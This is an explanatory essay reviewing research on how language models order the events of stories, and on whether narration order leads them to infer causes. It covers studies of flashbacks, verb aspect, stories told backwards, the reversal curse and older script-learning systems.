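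*Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) reports that the order of sentences in unlabelled text is only weakly correlated with the order of events, and offers this as a reason why models might find event order hard to learn. It also reports that models of the time, including GPT-4, contradicted themselves in at least 27 percent of their predictions, for instance by placing one event both before and after another. The 27 percent figure applies to older models, but the weak correlation is a property of text, which newer models also train on.

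### Whole stories

Sakhawat and colleagues come closest to testing what the hypothesis requires. They wrote the narratives for the study, so the models are unlikely to have had them in their training data. Most are personal stories set in Bangladesh, and the rest include literary pieces with flashbacks, engineering timelines and short scenes. The median length is 241 words and the longest is 1,279. In one, the reader learns late in the text that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", and has to place this before an interview that the narrator described much earlier in it.

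The researchers labelled each of the 101,880 pairs of events with one of Allen's 13 relations. Of the 80,406 pairs labelled "before" or "after", 23.9 percent are reversed. The reversals are unevenly spread, with none in 90 of the narratives and more than 20 percent in 107. Dates are scarce, as they are in novels, and only 22 narratives mention a year or a day of the month.

The five models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and Mistral-Nemo. Each received a story and a numbered list of its events, and had to fill in a grid with a row and a column for every event. The grid covered each pair of events twice, once in each direction, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers contradicted each other.

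DeepSeek did best, with an accuracy of 45.2 percent, well below the 60.7 percent baseline of always answering "before". Much of this gap came from formatting errors. The models often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row, and the researchers' software then discarded the whole row, leaving only 60 percent of DeepSeek's cells and 48 percent of GPT-6-Luna's usable. Software that tolerated these errors recovered most of the missing cells and brought DeepSeek level with the baseline.

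On the cells that the stricter software accepted, DeepSeek was right 75.3 percent of the time and GPT-6-Luna 72.8 percent. Always answering "before" on the same cells would have scored 59.4 and 62.0 percent, respectively. The models' scores are slightly inflated because more of the accepted cells came from stories with few events. Gemini and Qwen did worse than always answering "before" would have, even on their own accepted cells, and Mistral produced almost nothing usable.

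The models were best at telling which of two events came first and whether one happened entirely within the other. They almost never recognised when two events partly overlapped, a general weakness that matters less for deciding who started a quarrel.

Self-contradiction was a poor guide to error, because a model's timeline of a story can be coherent and still wrong. DeepSeek gave contradictory answers on only 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 37.6 percent for Qwen, but it was still wrong on about a quarter of the cells it answered.

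The models' errors came mostly from misreading the story rather than from failing to put the facts together. Suppose a model gets the order of the loan and the bicycle wrong. If it correctly placed the loan before the job loss, and the job loss before the bicycle, then it had the facts it needed and failed to combine them. Only 4.4 percent of DeepSeek's errors on events two or more sentences apart were of this kind, although such a chain was available for 78.1 percent of its correct answers.

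These misreadings also cluster around particular events. In stories where DeepSeek made at least five errors, the event with the most errors was involved in 31 percent of them on average. This makes sense, because a model that misplaces the loan will order it wrongly relative to several other events. Errors within a story are therefore less likely to cancel out than if they were scattered at random.

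### Flashbacks and the order of the list

The numbered list makes the result on flashbacks harder to interpret. Its order matched the narration order on 93.3 percent of pairs, so a model that seemed to rely on narration order might have been relying on the list instead.

The researchers separated the effects of narration order and list order by sorting the before-or-after pairs into four groups, according to whether each order matched event order. For example, a story might mention the bicycle before the loan, although the loan came first. If the list puts the loan first, only the list matches event order. If the list also puts the bicycle first, neither does. In the other two groups, the narration matches event order, and the list either matches it or doesn't.

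DeepSeek's accuracy on the cells it answered was between 0.91 and 0.92 when at most one of the two orders, the story's or the list's, was misleading. It fell to 0.74 when both were, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.83. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, and its accuracy fell to 0.71. Gemini's accuracy fell to 0.38 or lower whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the story.

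Gemini may have been following the order of the list, as the researchers suggest, or it may have favored the answer "before". Both would produce the same errors, because the way the researchers numbered the pairs makes "after" correct exactly when the list puts the later event first. DeepSeek's errors need another explanation, since it did well when the order of the list was the only misleading cue.

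A model that reads a story in training has no list of events to help or mislead it, so its performance on flashbacks might fall between DeepSeek's 0.74 and 0.92, though nobody has tested this.

These figures also give a rough estimate of *m*, the share of reversals that a reader fails to recognise. DeepSeek was wrong on about 23 percent of the reversed pairs it answered, and about three-quarters of those errors followed narration order, so *m* is around 0.17, or one reversal in six. About 76 percent of the before-or-after pairs are narrated in event order. By the formula in the previous section, DeepSeek would therefore be right about 95 percent of the time when it assumes that events happened in the order they are narrated.

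That is a good result, but it probably overstates what a model learns in training. DeepSeek wrote an average of about 20,000 tokens for each story, most of them reasoning. During pretraining, a model has to predict the next token without reasoning in writing first. A later section covers the separate question of whether building an explicit timeline before answering helps.

The evidence for a flashback effect is also weaker than the averages suggest. Before the test, the researchers predicted that accuracy would be lower on reversed pairs, and it was for all four models with enough usable answers. DeepSeek's accuracy, for example, fell from 54.3 to 41.5 percent with missing cells counted as wrong. But reversal had no significant effect in any model in a regression that adjusted for the distance between sentences and for the correct label.

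Sakhawat and colleagues argue that this regression couldn't have found the effect. "After" is correct exactly when the list puts the later event first, so adjusting for the correct label also removes the influence of the list. Accuracy also drops mainly when the list and the narration are both misleading. When they dropped that adjustment and examined the combination of list and narration, the effect was significant for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but not for GPT-6-Luna. Their argument seems right, given how they numbered the pairs. But they chose the new analysis after seeing the old one fail, so another team should repeat it on new stories.

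The test has other limits. Most of the models were cheap, and the whole run cost less than nine dollars. Each model answered once, in a single and rather awkward format. The researchers haven't measured how well annotators agree on these stories, so nobody knows how people would score. In 32 of the 360 narratives, the answer key contradicts itself because one event meets a second, the second meets a third, and the first also meets the third, which is impossible if the middle event takes any time. Leaving those narratives out doesn't change the ranking of the models.

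It's also unclear which cues the models missed. "Had" followed by a participle, the usual sign of a flashback in English, appears in 83 percent of the narratives. Calendar words didn't seem to help. DeepSeek got 72.0 percent of pairs right when both events were in sentences with such words and 74.8 percent when neither was. Most of these words were weekdays, months and clock times, which are little help in ordering events if the reader doesn't know, for example, which Tuesday is meant.

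### "Washed" and "was washing"

Verbs can show whether an event was finished, as well as whether it came before another. "Rob washed the dishes" presents the washing as finished, while "Rob was washing the dishes" leaves open whether he finished. Linguists call this difference aspect. It affects which events a reader thinks were still going on when something else happened, and therefore which events could have caused it.

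de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, tested seven models on 16 short narratives that linguists had already used with people. In one, Rob washes or is washing the dishes while Alisha arranges flowers in a special vase. After several sentences about Alisha's bad day, there is a sudden loud noise. The only difference between the two versions is the form of the verb.

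In one experiment, the models had to classify a short phrase about the story's outcome as true or false. If the story says "Lena ran down the stairs", for example, "Lena downstairs" should be true. "Lena was running down the stairs" doesn't alone establish that she got there, so the researchers counted "Lena not downstairs" as true.

| Verb form | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
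| Ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people on finished events but did far worse on unfinished ones. The researchers used 30 versions of each prompt, so the wording of any one version probably doesn't explain the gap. The problem remained when they removed the rest of the story.

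The expected answers for the unfinished events are debatable. Someone who was running down the stairs several sentences ago has probably reached the bottom by now, and many people in the study didn't give the expected answer either. But people's answers still depended much more on the verb than the models' answers did. The models seem to have treated any process that had started as having reached its usual end.

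When asked what caused the loud noise, the models, like people, were more likely to mention the dishes if Rob "was washing" them. Most models mentioned the dishes less often than people did, though the larger models came closer. So the models did use information from the verb, even when they failed the question about outcomes.

The study is about completion and cause, so it can't show how often models get the order of events wrong. It's also fairly old, having tested GPT-4o and six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. But it suggests that models can correctly explain how grammar expresses time when asked, without reliably using it to interpret a story.

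### Novels and films

The longest narrative in the test by Sakhawat and colleagues would fill about four pages of a paperback, but a novel may put hundreds of pages between a flashback and the events it explains. We found no 2026 test of a frontier model on event order in long or non-linear written fiction, so it's unclear whether the newest models do better on such fiction or only on short passages.

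In the nearest recent study, *NEST*, Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) gave models two events from a full-length film and asked how they were related, for example whether one caused the other. The dataset has 1,005 films, with about 103 labelled events in each. The best F1 score was 0.34 without training on the task and 0.49 with it. But the scoring treats "before", "after" and "overlap" as a single answer, so these scores don't show whether a model can identify which event happened first.

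The results are also hard to compare with those for written stories for other reasons. A model may fail on a film because it has trouble with the pictures, the sound or an hour and a half of video, rather than with how the events are related. Another language model produced most of the labels. Human annotators fully checked the labels for only five films, where their agreement with the automatic labels was moderate (a kappa of about 0.50, compared with 0.57 between annotators).

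Models can keep track of narration order over long texts. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether two Llama 3 models could tell which of two segments of a novel came first in the text. It traced their answers to a single attention head, one of the many small components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. This head stores a simple signal of when each segment appeared and retrieves it when the model answers. Removing or strengthening the signal substantially changed the models' accuracy.

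A model therefore already has a record of what it read first, but it has to infer what happened first from tense, connectives and the plot. The researchers don't yet know whether models also use this record when they reason about causes in a story.

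## Do models take what is told first for the cause?

Language models sometimes take the event told first for the cause, both when they answer questions about a story and after training on text that always mentions events in one order. But the clearest experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and text much simpler than fiction. Varying the order in about a tenth of the training examples was also enough to weaken the tendency.

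The position heuristic is the inference that X causes Y because the text mentions X before Y. It is easy to confuse with the post hoc fallacy, the inference that X causes Y because X happened before Y. When the story of Tom and Mara is told backward, a reader who uses the position heuristic will think that Tom hid because Mara took his bicycle. When it is told in event order, Tom borrows the money and then loses his job. A reader who commits the post hoc fallacy may decide that he lost his job because of the debt, though nothing in the story indicates this. A model that identifies the order of events perfectly could still make that mistake.

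If a model misreads a story in a prompt, the mistake affects only its answers about that story. A mistake during training could affect how it judges debts and bicycles in general, because training changes the model's parameters. Training therefore bears more directly on learned values, but most of the experiments test how models read stories in prompts.

### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, built about 2,500 short narratives from known causal chains. They had a language model invent events, linked some of these at random into a chain, and had the model write a sentence for each link. Some narratives run forward from the first cause, and others run backward from the final effect. One backward narrative starts with a charity fundraiser that was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons,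 then moves to the wine tasting, which took place because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd.

These stories are easier to follow than most fiction because every sentence states explicitly what caused what. Some of the researchers, who didn't know the underlying chains, tried to rebuild them from a random sample of 100 narratives and succeeded 98 percent of the time.

The researchers then asked models about ten pairs of events from each story, and whether event A caused event B, directly or indirectly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and report on GPT-4o in most detail. GPT-4o did very well on forward tellings, but its accuracy fell on backward tellings, and it fell further as the chains grew longer. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. Neither did showing it worked examples, even though one of them was told backwards.

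Asking for the whole causal chain at once did help. When the researchers read the answers off the chain that GPT-4o had extracted, the model did as well on backward tellings as on forward ones. When they gave it both the chain and the story and asked the questions again, the improvement disappeared. So GPT-4o could work out the right order of causes and still answer wrongly when given that order. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain forces a model to take in the whole story, while seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

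In this test, a model that wrongly denies that the art exhibition led to the fundraiser may have swapped cause and effect, or it may have missed a link in the chain. The researchers report that models often did treat the event told earlier as the cause. But a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes, and missed links would also become more common in longer chains.

The result also held on causal chains from CauseNet, a large database of causal claims collected from the web. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both did worse on backward tellings. As before, extracting the chain brought GPT-4o's accuracy on backward tellings close to its accuracy on forward ones. A model wrote the sentences for one set of these narratives, and another set was made by joining real sentences from Wikipedia and other websites.

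Some of the joined narratives are very odd. One runs backward through a chain in which bankruptcy leads to bad credit, rejection and finally anger. It opens with a description of a "serial bully" and continues with what reads like an advertisement for secured loans. The model-written version states three times that rejection "ignited a fire within her". Clumsy writing may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy, but probably not all of it, because the drop also appears in the simpler narratives that people could follow almost perfectly.

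Models also relied on their existing beliefs. Yamin and colleagues chose causal claims that GPT-4o classed as atypical, such as a link from streambank erosion to higher prices, and told the stories in chronological order so that narration order wouldn't affect the results. In the narratives made of real sentences, GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of the questions correctly when the story agreed with its beliefs and 52.1 percent when the two conflicted. If a model learned a false expectation about causes in training, it might well interpret later stories to fit that expectation and miss the evidence against it.

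### Why position might carry so much weight

Models may track the order of mention because it helps them find facts in a text. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gave models lists of facts like "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and asked what Bob eats. Before the models answered, their internal state reflected the relevant fact's position in the list more than the name in the question.

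Zhou measured the average change in this state when the question moves from one fact to another, and added that change to the model's state while the model was reading a new list of four facts. The question stayed the same, but the answer moved to the fact at the intended position in 84 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54 percent for Gemma-3-4B and 36 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The answer was easiest to move to the first fact in a list.

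The experiment shows only that information about what came first is readily available when a model answers a question. It does not involve causes, and finding facts by position is sensible. But a model unsure about a cause could use position in place of evidence.

Models seem to overlook what comes first in one kind of story, though. In the story of the dishes and the loud noise, de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may have overlooked the dishes because models are poor at connecting an effect with a distant cause. A model that always picked the first event as the cause would have mentioned the dishes more often. The position heuristic is therefore better understood as a way of choosing which of two named events is the cause than as a general preference for the start of the story.

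### "Then" mistaken for "so"

Models also commit the post hoc fallacy when they read. In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) joined 600 pairs of sentences with each of "then", "after", "so" and "because", in both orders. Fifteen native speakers rated each of the 4,800 results, and the word with the highest average rating became the right answer, except for pairs that people judged to be unrelated. The researchers wrote some pairs to be causal, such as a bitter coffee and a child who spits it out, and others to be merely sequential.

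They tested seven models. GPT-4o did best, with an average accuracy of 0.72 across three versions of the task in its best setting. Models tended to do badly when the effect came before the cause and "because" was the right word. They also did badly when one event merely preceded the other, and often treated these "then" pairs as if they called for "so", which is a simple form of the post hoc fallacy. However, some pairs that people liked best with "then" may also have sounded acceptable with "so".

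In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on one version of the task rose steadily with model size, and the differences between the four connectives tended to shrink. The study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other researchers later turned this kind of material into pictures and found that two leading models did worse when the pictures showed the events in reverse order.

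*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also reports that putting the effect before the cause significantly lowered the accuracy of some models, especially when the text only implied the causal link. That is worrying for fiction, where narrators often leave the reader to work out why something happened.

Reasoning models may have weak causal judgment too. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, to fill in the steps between causes and effects taken from online arguments about climate change. They then asked each model whether each of its steps caused the next. The models mostly answered yes, and reasoning models differed little from the others. The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly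 on associations between the events. The study used short phrases about the climate, so its results are weak evidence of how a reasoning model would handle a story told backwards.

### Seeing causes everywhere, or nowhere

The post hoc fallacy may be part of a broader tendency to infer causes where there are none, which researchers call causal hallucination. A survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, traces the finding to a 2023 evaluation of GPT models. It suggests this may happen because writers often mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely say that two events are unrelated, so models are trained on many examples of causes and few of coincidences.

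Newer results show that the tendency isn't universal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, tested models on pairs of events from news articles, half of them causally related. They subtracted each model's accuracy on unrelated pairs from its accuracy on causal pairs. The table gives the difference in percentage points. A positive number means the model saw too many causes, and a negative number means it missed too many.

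| Model | Under 300 words | 600 to 1,000 words | Under 20 events | 40 to 60 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.2 | +46.8 | +40.6 | +17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.0 | +29.3 | +19.3 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49.3 | −12.3 | −1.0 | −60.7 |
| The same Qwen model, retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +35.6 | +44.7 | +41.4 | +27.9 |

The researchers compared texts of different lengths with similar numbers of events, and texts of similar length with different numbers of events. All the models they tested reported more causes, relative to the ones they missed, in the longest texts than in the shortest, and fewer when there were more events. Novels are long and full of events, so we can't tell from these results which way a model would err on one. Prompting models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and mostly made them miss more causes.

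A different method did reduce the imbalance. It estimates how likely the later event was given the earlier one, P<sub>1</sub>, and how likely it would have been without the earlier one, P<sub>2</sub>. It infers a cause only if

P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>2</sub> > 0.

People who commit the post hoc fallacy don't check whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. Tom may have lost his job after borrowing the money, but if he would have lost it anyway, the loan didn't cause it.

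Training can also help. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, Zhao and Yan (2026) studied small models (up to 1.5 billion parameters), where the problem is especially severe. Further training on examples of step-by-step causal reasoning substantially reduced it, and the improvement carried over to other datasets.

Models may also judge cause by overlap in meaning, rather than by order or time. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) reports that models are more likely to judge that one statement explains another when the two share words or concepts, and that larger models are more prone to this mistake. But overlap is the same in both directions, so it might lead a model to connect the debt with the bicycle without indicating which led to which. The model would have to get the direction from something else, possibly the order of mention.

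### Training on text in a single order

To study what a model learns in training, researchers need events it can't already know about. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events called "event1", "event2" and so on, and decided which caused which. They then generated tens of thousands of short texts that stated only the order of events, not the causes, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71".

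The researchers wrote these texts in two versions that give the same information about time. One always mentioned the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and the other always mentioned it second ("Y followed X"). They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on each version, meaning they continued its training on that text.

Then they tested pairs in which X really did cause Y. Each model had three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. The researchers didn't ask it a question. They looked at how probable it found sentences expressing each option, and more exactly at the last event number in each sentence:

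p(X → Y) = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t ∈ T</sub> P<sub>θ</sub>(last event number in t | the rest of t).

Here T is the set of wordings for "X causes Y", |T| is the number of wordings, and θ again stands for the model's parameters. The model's answer was the option with the highest score. Random guessing would give "X causes Y" a third of the time.

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
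|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

"X causes Y" and "Y is caused by X" mean the same thing, but the models treated them as almost unrelated. They did well only when the test sentence mentioned the two events in the same order as the training sentences.

Next-token prediction explains why. A model trained on many sentences like "event67 occurred prior to event71" learns that 71 is likely to appear in a sentence that starts with event67, so it also gives 71 a high probability after "Event67 can cause event". It has not been trained to produce 67 after 71.

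The same process also makes the result less alarming, because a model trained on "X preceded Y" doesn't form a stable belief that X is the cause. Joshi and colleagues note that it will almost always predict "X is caused by Y" too, because that sentence also puts X first. When they balanced the wordings so that order gave no advantage, the model chose "X causes Y" only 23.14 percent of the time, less often than by guessing. The pattern was just as strong with sentences that had no causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y".

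So the experiment mainly shows that the model reproduces the word order it learned. Whether this leads to a false belief about causes depends on how people describe causes. If most causal sentences put the cause first, as "X led to Y" does, a model that repeats the order of its training text will usually name the first-mentioned event as the cause.

The problem also occurs with sentences about place. The researchers trained another model on statements about whether events happened in the same place, again in a fixed order, and tested it on events with no causal connection. When the test sentence matched the training order, the model answered that one event caused the other in 90.5 percent of cases. With balanced wordings, it correctly answered that there was no connection 68 percent of the time.

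Larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also answered according to the order of mention. But mixing even 10 percent opposite-order sentences into the data reduced the gap between the two ways of wording the test.

### What remains when the order varies

Once the training text mixed both orders, the models' main error became the post hoc fallacy. They had learned which event came first, and the 7B model correctly inferred in 76.85 percent of cases that the later event did not cause the earlier one. But more often than chance, the models also inferred that the earlier event caused the later one, and the larger models made this error more often than the smaller ones.

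A third is a rather low threshold for calling this a fallacy, because a reasoner who knows that X came first can rule out "Y causes X". If it guessed between the two remaining options, it would choose "X causes Y" half the time without committing the fallacy. A second version of the test avoids this problem by offering only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y". The 7B model still chose "X causes Y" 71.29 percent of the time. Those answers were true, since the test used only pairs in which X did cause Y, but nothing in the training text justified them.

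To correct this, Joshi and colleagues added statements about some pairs of events, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". The model then more often said that there was no causal relation between pairs for which it had seen no such statement. It had apparently learned that coming first isn't enough to make an event a cause.

But people rarely write sentences like "event6 does not cause event8", if the survey's explanation of causal hallucination is right. Novelists have even less reason to write them. Few would pause to say that Tom's loan had nothing to do with his losing his job. Storytellers usually mention an event because it matters later, so treating earlier events as causes may help in following fiction but mislead in real life. No one seems to have tested whether models learn this strategy from fiction and apply it to real life.

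Joshi and colleagues trained models on statements about whether Y would still have happened without X, to see if they would learn about causes. The 7B model then identified the cause in 28.7 percent of cases, no better than guessing, and larger models did no better. If that is also true of real text, a model may learn less about blame than a person would from a character's line such as "if he had only paid her in June, I'd still have my bicycle."

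### The reversal curse

The dependence on word order is closely related to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. For instance, it might learn that Tom is the man who borrowed Mara's savings, and later be unable to say who borrowed Mara's savings.

A fair test has to reverse the relation correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that reversing a fact sometimes takes more than swapping the names. The reverse of "Tom borrowed from Mara" is "Mara lent to Tom", so a model that says "Mara borrowed from Tom" has wrongly kept the verb. Similarly, "X causes Y" implies "Y is caused by X" but not "Y causes X". Joshi and colleagues' models showed both the reversal curse, which is a failure to draw a valid conclusion, and the position heuristic, which leads to an invalid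 one.

Recent work supports the view that training order causes reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate the effect of order from the meaning of the relations. Its models had learned to invert a relation but still failed when the training text gave only one direction. When the training text used both directions, they did almost equally well on forward and reverse questions.

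Getting both directions right doesn't mean that a model stores the fact as a single idea. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words, which largely avoid the reversal curse. They found signs that these models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. The models could answer reverse questions only if training had made them predict the first part of the fact as well as the second. If ordinary language models do something similar, reading that unpaid debts lead to quarrels would do little to help them suggest an unpaid debt when given a quarrel to explain.

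### Fiction already mixes its orders

One could object that none of this applies to real stories, because they already vary their order. Nearly a quarter of the pairs in the stories by Sakhawat and colleagues are reversed, well above the 10 percent that weakened the position heuristic.

Joshi and colleagues also searched real training text for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. They used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. When the words for cause and effect appeared within about 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77 percent of the time. They conclude that pretraining text supports the position heuristic. It does so weakly, since a model that assumes the first-mentioned event is the cause will be right more often than not. But the effect came first in 39 percent of the mentions, and judging by their own experiment,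 that should be enough variety to weaken the heuristic considerably.

The count relies on the assumption that the Pile resembles Llama 2's training data, which isn't public. Nearby mentions of "smoking" and "cancer" can come from a headline or a list as easily as from a claim about causes. A flashback usually separates an effect from its cause by far more than 50 characters, so the count is weak evidence of how fiction orders them.

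An average can also hide what matters most, which is whether each kind of causal pair appears in both orders. In one hypothetical library, every kind of pair appears with the cause first 61 percent of the time, so a model trained on it sees every kind in both orders. In another, 61 percent of the kinds always appear with the cause first and the other 39 percent always appear with the effect first. The average is the same, but the model sees each kind in only one order, which puts it in the same position as a model trained on Joshi and colleagues' one-sided text.

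Real fiction must lie somewhere in between. Quarrels and reconciliations appear in either order, but detective novels consistently show the body before they explain the murder. Varied order in other stories might not help a model much with pairs like the body and the murder. That depends on whether the model learns a general lesson about order or a separate one for each pair, and studies of the reversal curse suggest that at least some of the learning is separate.

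The mixed sentences in the experiment also stated the order of events unusually clearly, as in "Event71 followed event67". A novel may signal the order with a single "had", and models still make many mistakes on flashbacks. Text that reverses the order without saying so plainly might confuse a model about time as well as accustom it to both orders.

The objection seems right about the strongest form of the position heuristic. The near-total dependence on order that Joshi and colleagues found is unlikely to survive ordinary pretraining, at least for events that people write about in many ways. But the objection doesn't rule out the post hoc fallacy, which their models showed after the researchers had mixed the orders. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o, which was trained on an enormous amount of varied text, still did worse on stories told backwards.

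No published study seems to have repeated either main experiment on the leading models of 2026. Those models may read short stories told backward without trouble, since they reason in writing much better than GPT-4o did. It's harder to guess whether narration order still affects what they learn in training, because better reasoning when answering doesn't change how a model learned from each page, and using a larger Llama 2 model didn't prevent the problem.

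Repetition may matter more than size. When Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B model on a smaller set of texts, the position heuristic was strongest for the pairs of events that appeared most often. A single novel with an unusual structure probably does little harm. Sequences that writers repeatedly tell in the same order are a greater risk, and these are also where a model would learn how a restaurant meal or a murder investigation normally goes.

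## What do systems that learn routines from stories do with narration order?

Programs that learn routines from stories usually get the order of the steps right, largely because their designers prevented flashbacks from distorting it. Some designers used a separate program to work out event order. Others kept only the plainest passages of novels, or paid people to write new stories in event order. Language models are pretrained without any such safeguard. The systems in this section date from 2008 to 2018 and are much simpler than language models, so it is possible to calculate how many flashbacks it takes to reverse the order of a learned routine.

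### Scripts and shared characters

A script is a stored sequence of events typical of a situation. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson set out the idea in 1977, and their best-known example is the restaurant. The restaurant script has participants, such as a customer, a waiter and a cook, and events, such as entering, sitting down and asking for menus. It also records which events must come before others and what each one leads to.

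Scripts are close to descriptive norms, because they record what people usually do and when they do it. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, argue that a robot that goes to the cinema with someone should know to buy popcorn before finding a seat. Researchers first wrote scripts by hand, which took a lot of work. Li and colleagues mention a simple model of restaurant behaviour with 87 rules and a game about a school prom with more than 5,000.

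Chambers and Jurafsky (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, learned something similar from about a million news articles. They assumed that events belong together if they involve the same character. If an article reports that a man pleaded guilty and that a judge sentenced him, their program links "pleaded" with "sentenced" and notes the man's role in each. It then scores every pair of events by how much more often they share a character than chance would predict:

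pmi(*x*, *y*) = log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))].

Here P(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a linked pair consists of *x* and *y*, and P(*x*) and P(*y*) measure how common each event is. When the researchers gave the program a chain in which someone pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, its best suggestions for another event included being sentenced, paroled and indicted.

The score is the same whichever event the text mentions first, so it can't show that an indictment comes before a conviction and parole comes after. For the same reason, flashbacks don't affect it. In principle, the program would have formed the same groups if journalists had told every story backwards.

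Chambers and Jurafsky ordered the events with a separate classifier trained on the hand-labelled news articles of TimeBank. It used clues such as tense, aspect and whether two events were in the same sentence. It was right 72.1 percent of the time when deciding whether one event came before another or stood in some other relation to it. The program therefore didn't assume that narration order was event order, though the classifier could still get the order wrong in a flashback.

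### A test that came to reward narration order

Chambers and Jurafsky also invented a test of such programs, the narrative cloze. In each of 69 news stories, they chose the character involved in the most events and listed those events by hand. They then removed one event at a time and had the program rank the events that might fill the gap. In one of their examples, a football player called McCann throws two interceptions, Toledo pulls him aside and tells him he'll start, and McCann completes his first two passes. If the interceptions are removed, the program has to predict them from the other events.

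The test was very hard, and Chambers and Jurafsky didn't claim that even people could solve it. The program ranked about 9,000 candidates for each of 740 gaps. On average, the missing event ranked 1,160th when the program counted only pairs of verbs that shared a character, and 1,826th when it counted any two verbs in the same article.

The original test didn't include the gap's position in the text. *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) explains that the order of a document doesn't imply the order of events in the world, which is what scripts describe. From 2012, other researchers changed the test by generating the questions automatically, giving programs the position of the gap, and keeping every repetition of an event.

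The repetitions alone made the test much easier to pass without knowing any scripts. In one chain that Chambers quotes, "said" fills five of the ten places, so a program that always answers "said" scores 50 percent on that chain. In the original test, which counted each event once, it would have scored 17 percent.

Chambers trained several simple programs on 12.5 million news reports and checked how often the missing event was among their top 50 guesses. Always guessing the most common events worked 34 percent of the time. Counting how often one event follows another in the text raised this to 47 percent. The older score, which ignores order, worked only 4 percent of the time, or 39 percent once Chambers excluded rare events from the guesses.

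The revised test therefore rewards a program for guessing which event the text mentions next, even if another event happened next. Suppose a detective novel describes how the police find a man's body, how his family bury him, and finally how the gardener poisoned him. If the test removes the poisoning, the correct answer for what comes after the burial is "poisoning". A program that has learned the order in which detective novels narrate events will do better than one that has learned the order in which such events happen. Next-token prediction also favors narration order over event order.

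### Reading the order off the page

Yao and Huang (2018), in *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives*, treated narration order as event order instead of using a separate classifier for time. To make this assumption reliable, they looked for paragraphs of plain narration. In one of their examples, Beth pays a taxi driver, walks to her cottage, finds her keys, goes in, showers and changes her clothes.

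The program searched news articles, blogs and 11,038 novels by unpublished authors. At first, it selected only paragraphs with at least four sentences, most of them simple statements in the past tense about what someone did. No more than 20 percent of the sentences could be questions, exclamations or dialogue, and one character had to keep reappearing. A classifier trained on these paragraphs then found others like them, bringing the total to 287,000, including 189,000 from novels.

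None of the rules checks the order of events. Yao and Huang assumed that plain narration would follow event order, drawing on the idea from narrative theory that stories often do. Two judges then checked a sample of 150 paragraphs against a definition of a story as events arranged in their time sequence. They accepted 88 percent of the paragraphs that met the strict rules and 84 percent of those that the classifier added. For novels the figures were 88 and 92 percent, but each is based on only 25 paragraphs.

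The program listed the main event of each sentence in narration order and scored pairs with a formula called causal potential:

cp(*A*, *B*) = pmi(*A*, *B*) + log [P(*A* → *B*) / P(*B* → *A*)],

where P(*A* → *B*) is how often the text mentions *A* before *B*. If 80 paragraphs mention *A* first and 20 mention *B* first, the second term is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. For the opposite order it is −1.4. Earlier researchers had used this score to find causes, which comes close to writing the position heuristic as a formula. Yao and Huang used it only to find which event usually happens first.

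Most of the results were sensible sequences, such as "meet, marry" and "drive, park, get out". Judges accepted about 75 percent of the top 19,000 pairs and 69 percent of the top 25,000 longer chains. The rejected pairs weren't necessarily backwards, since some events have no usual order.

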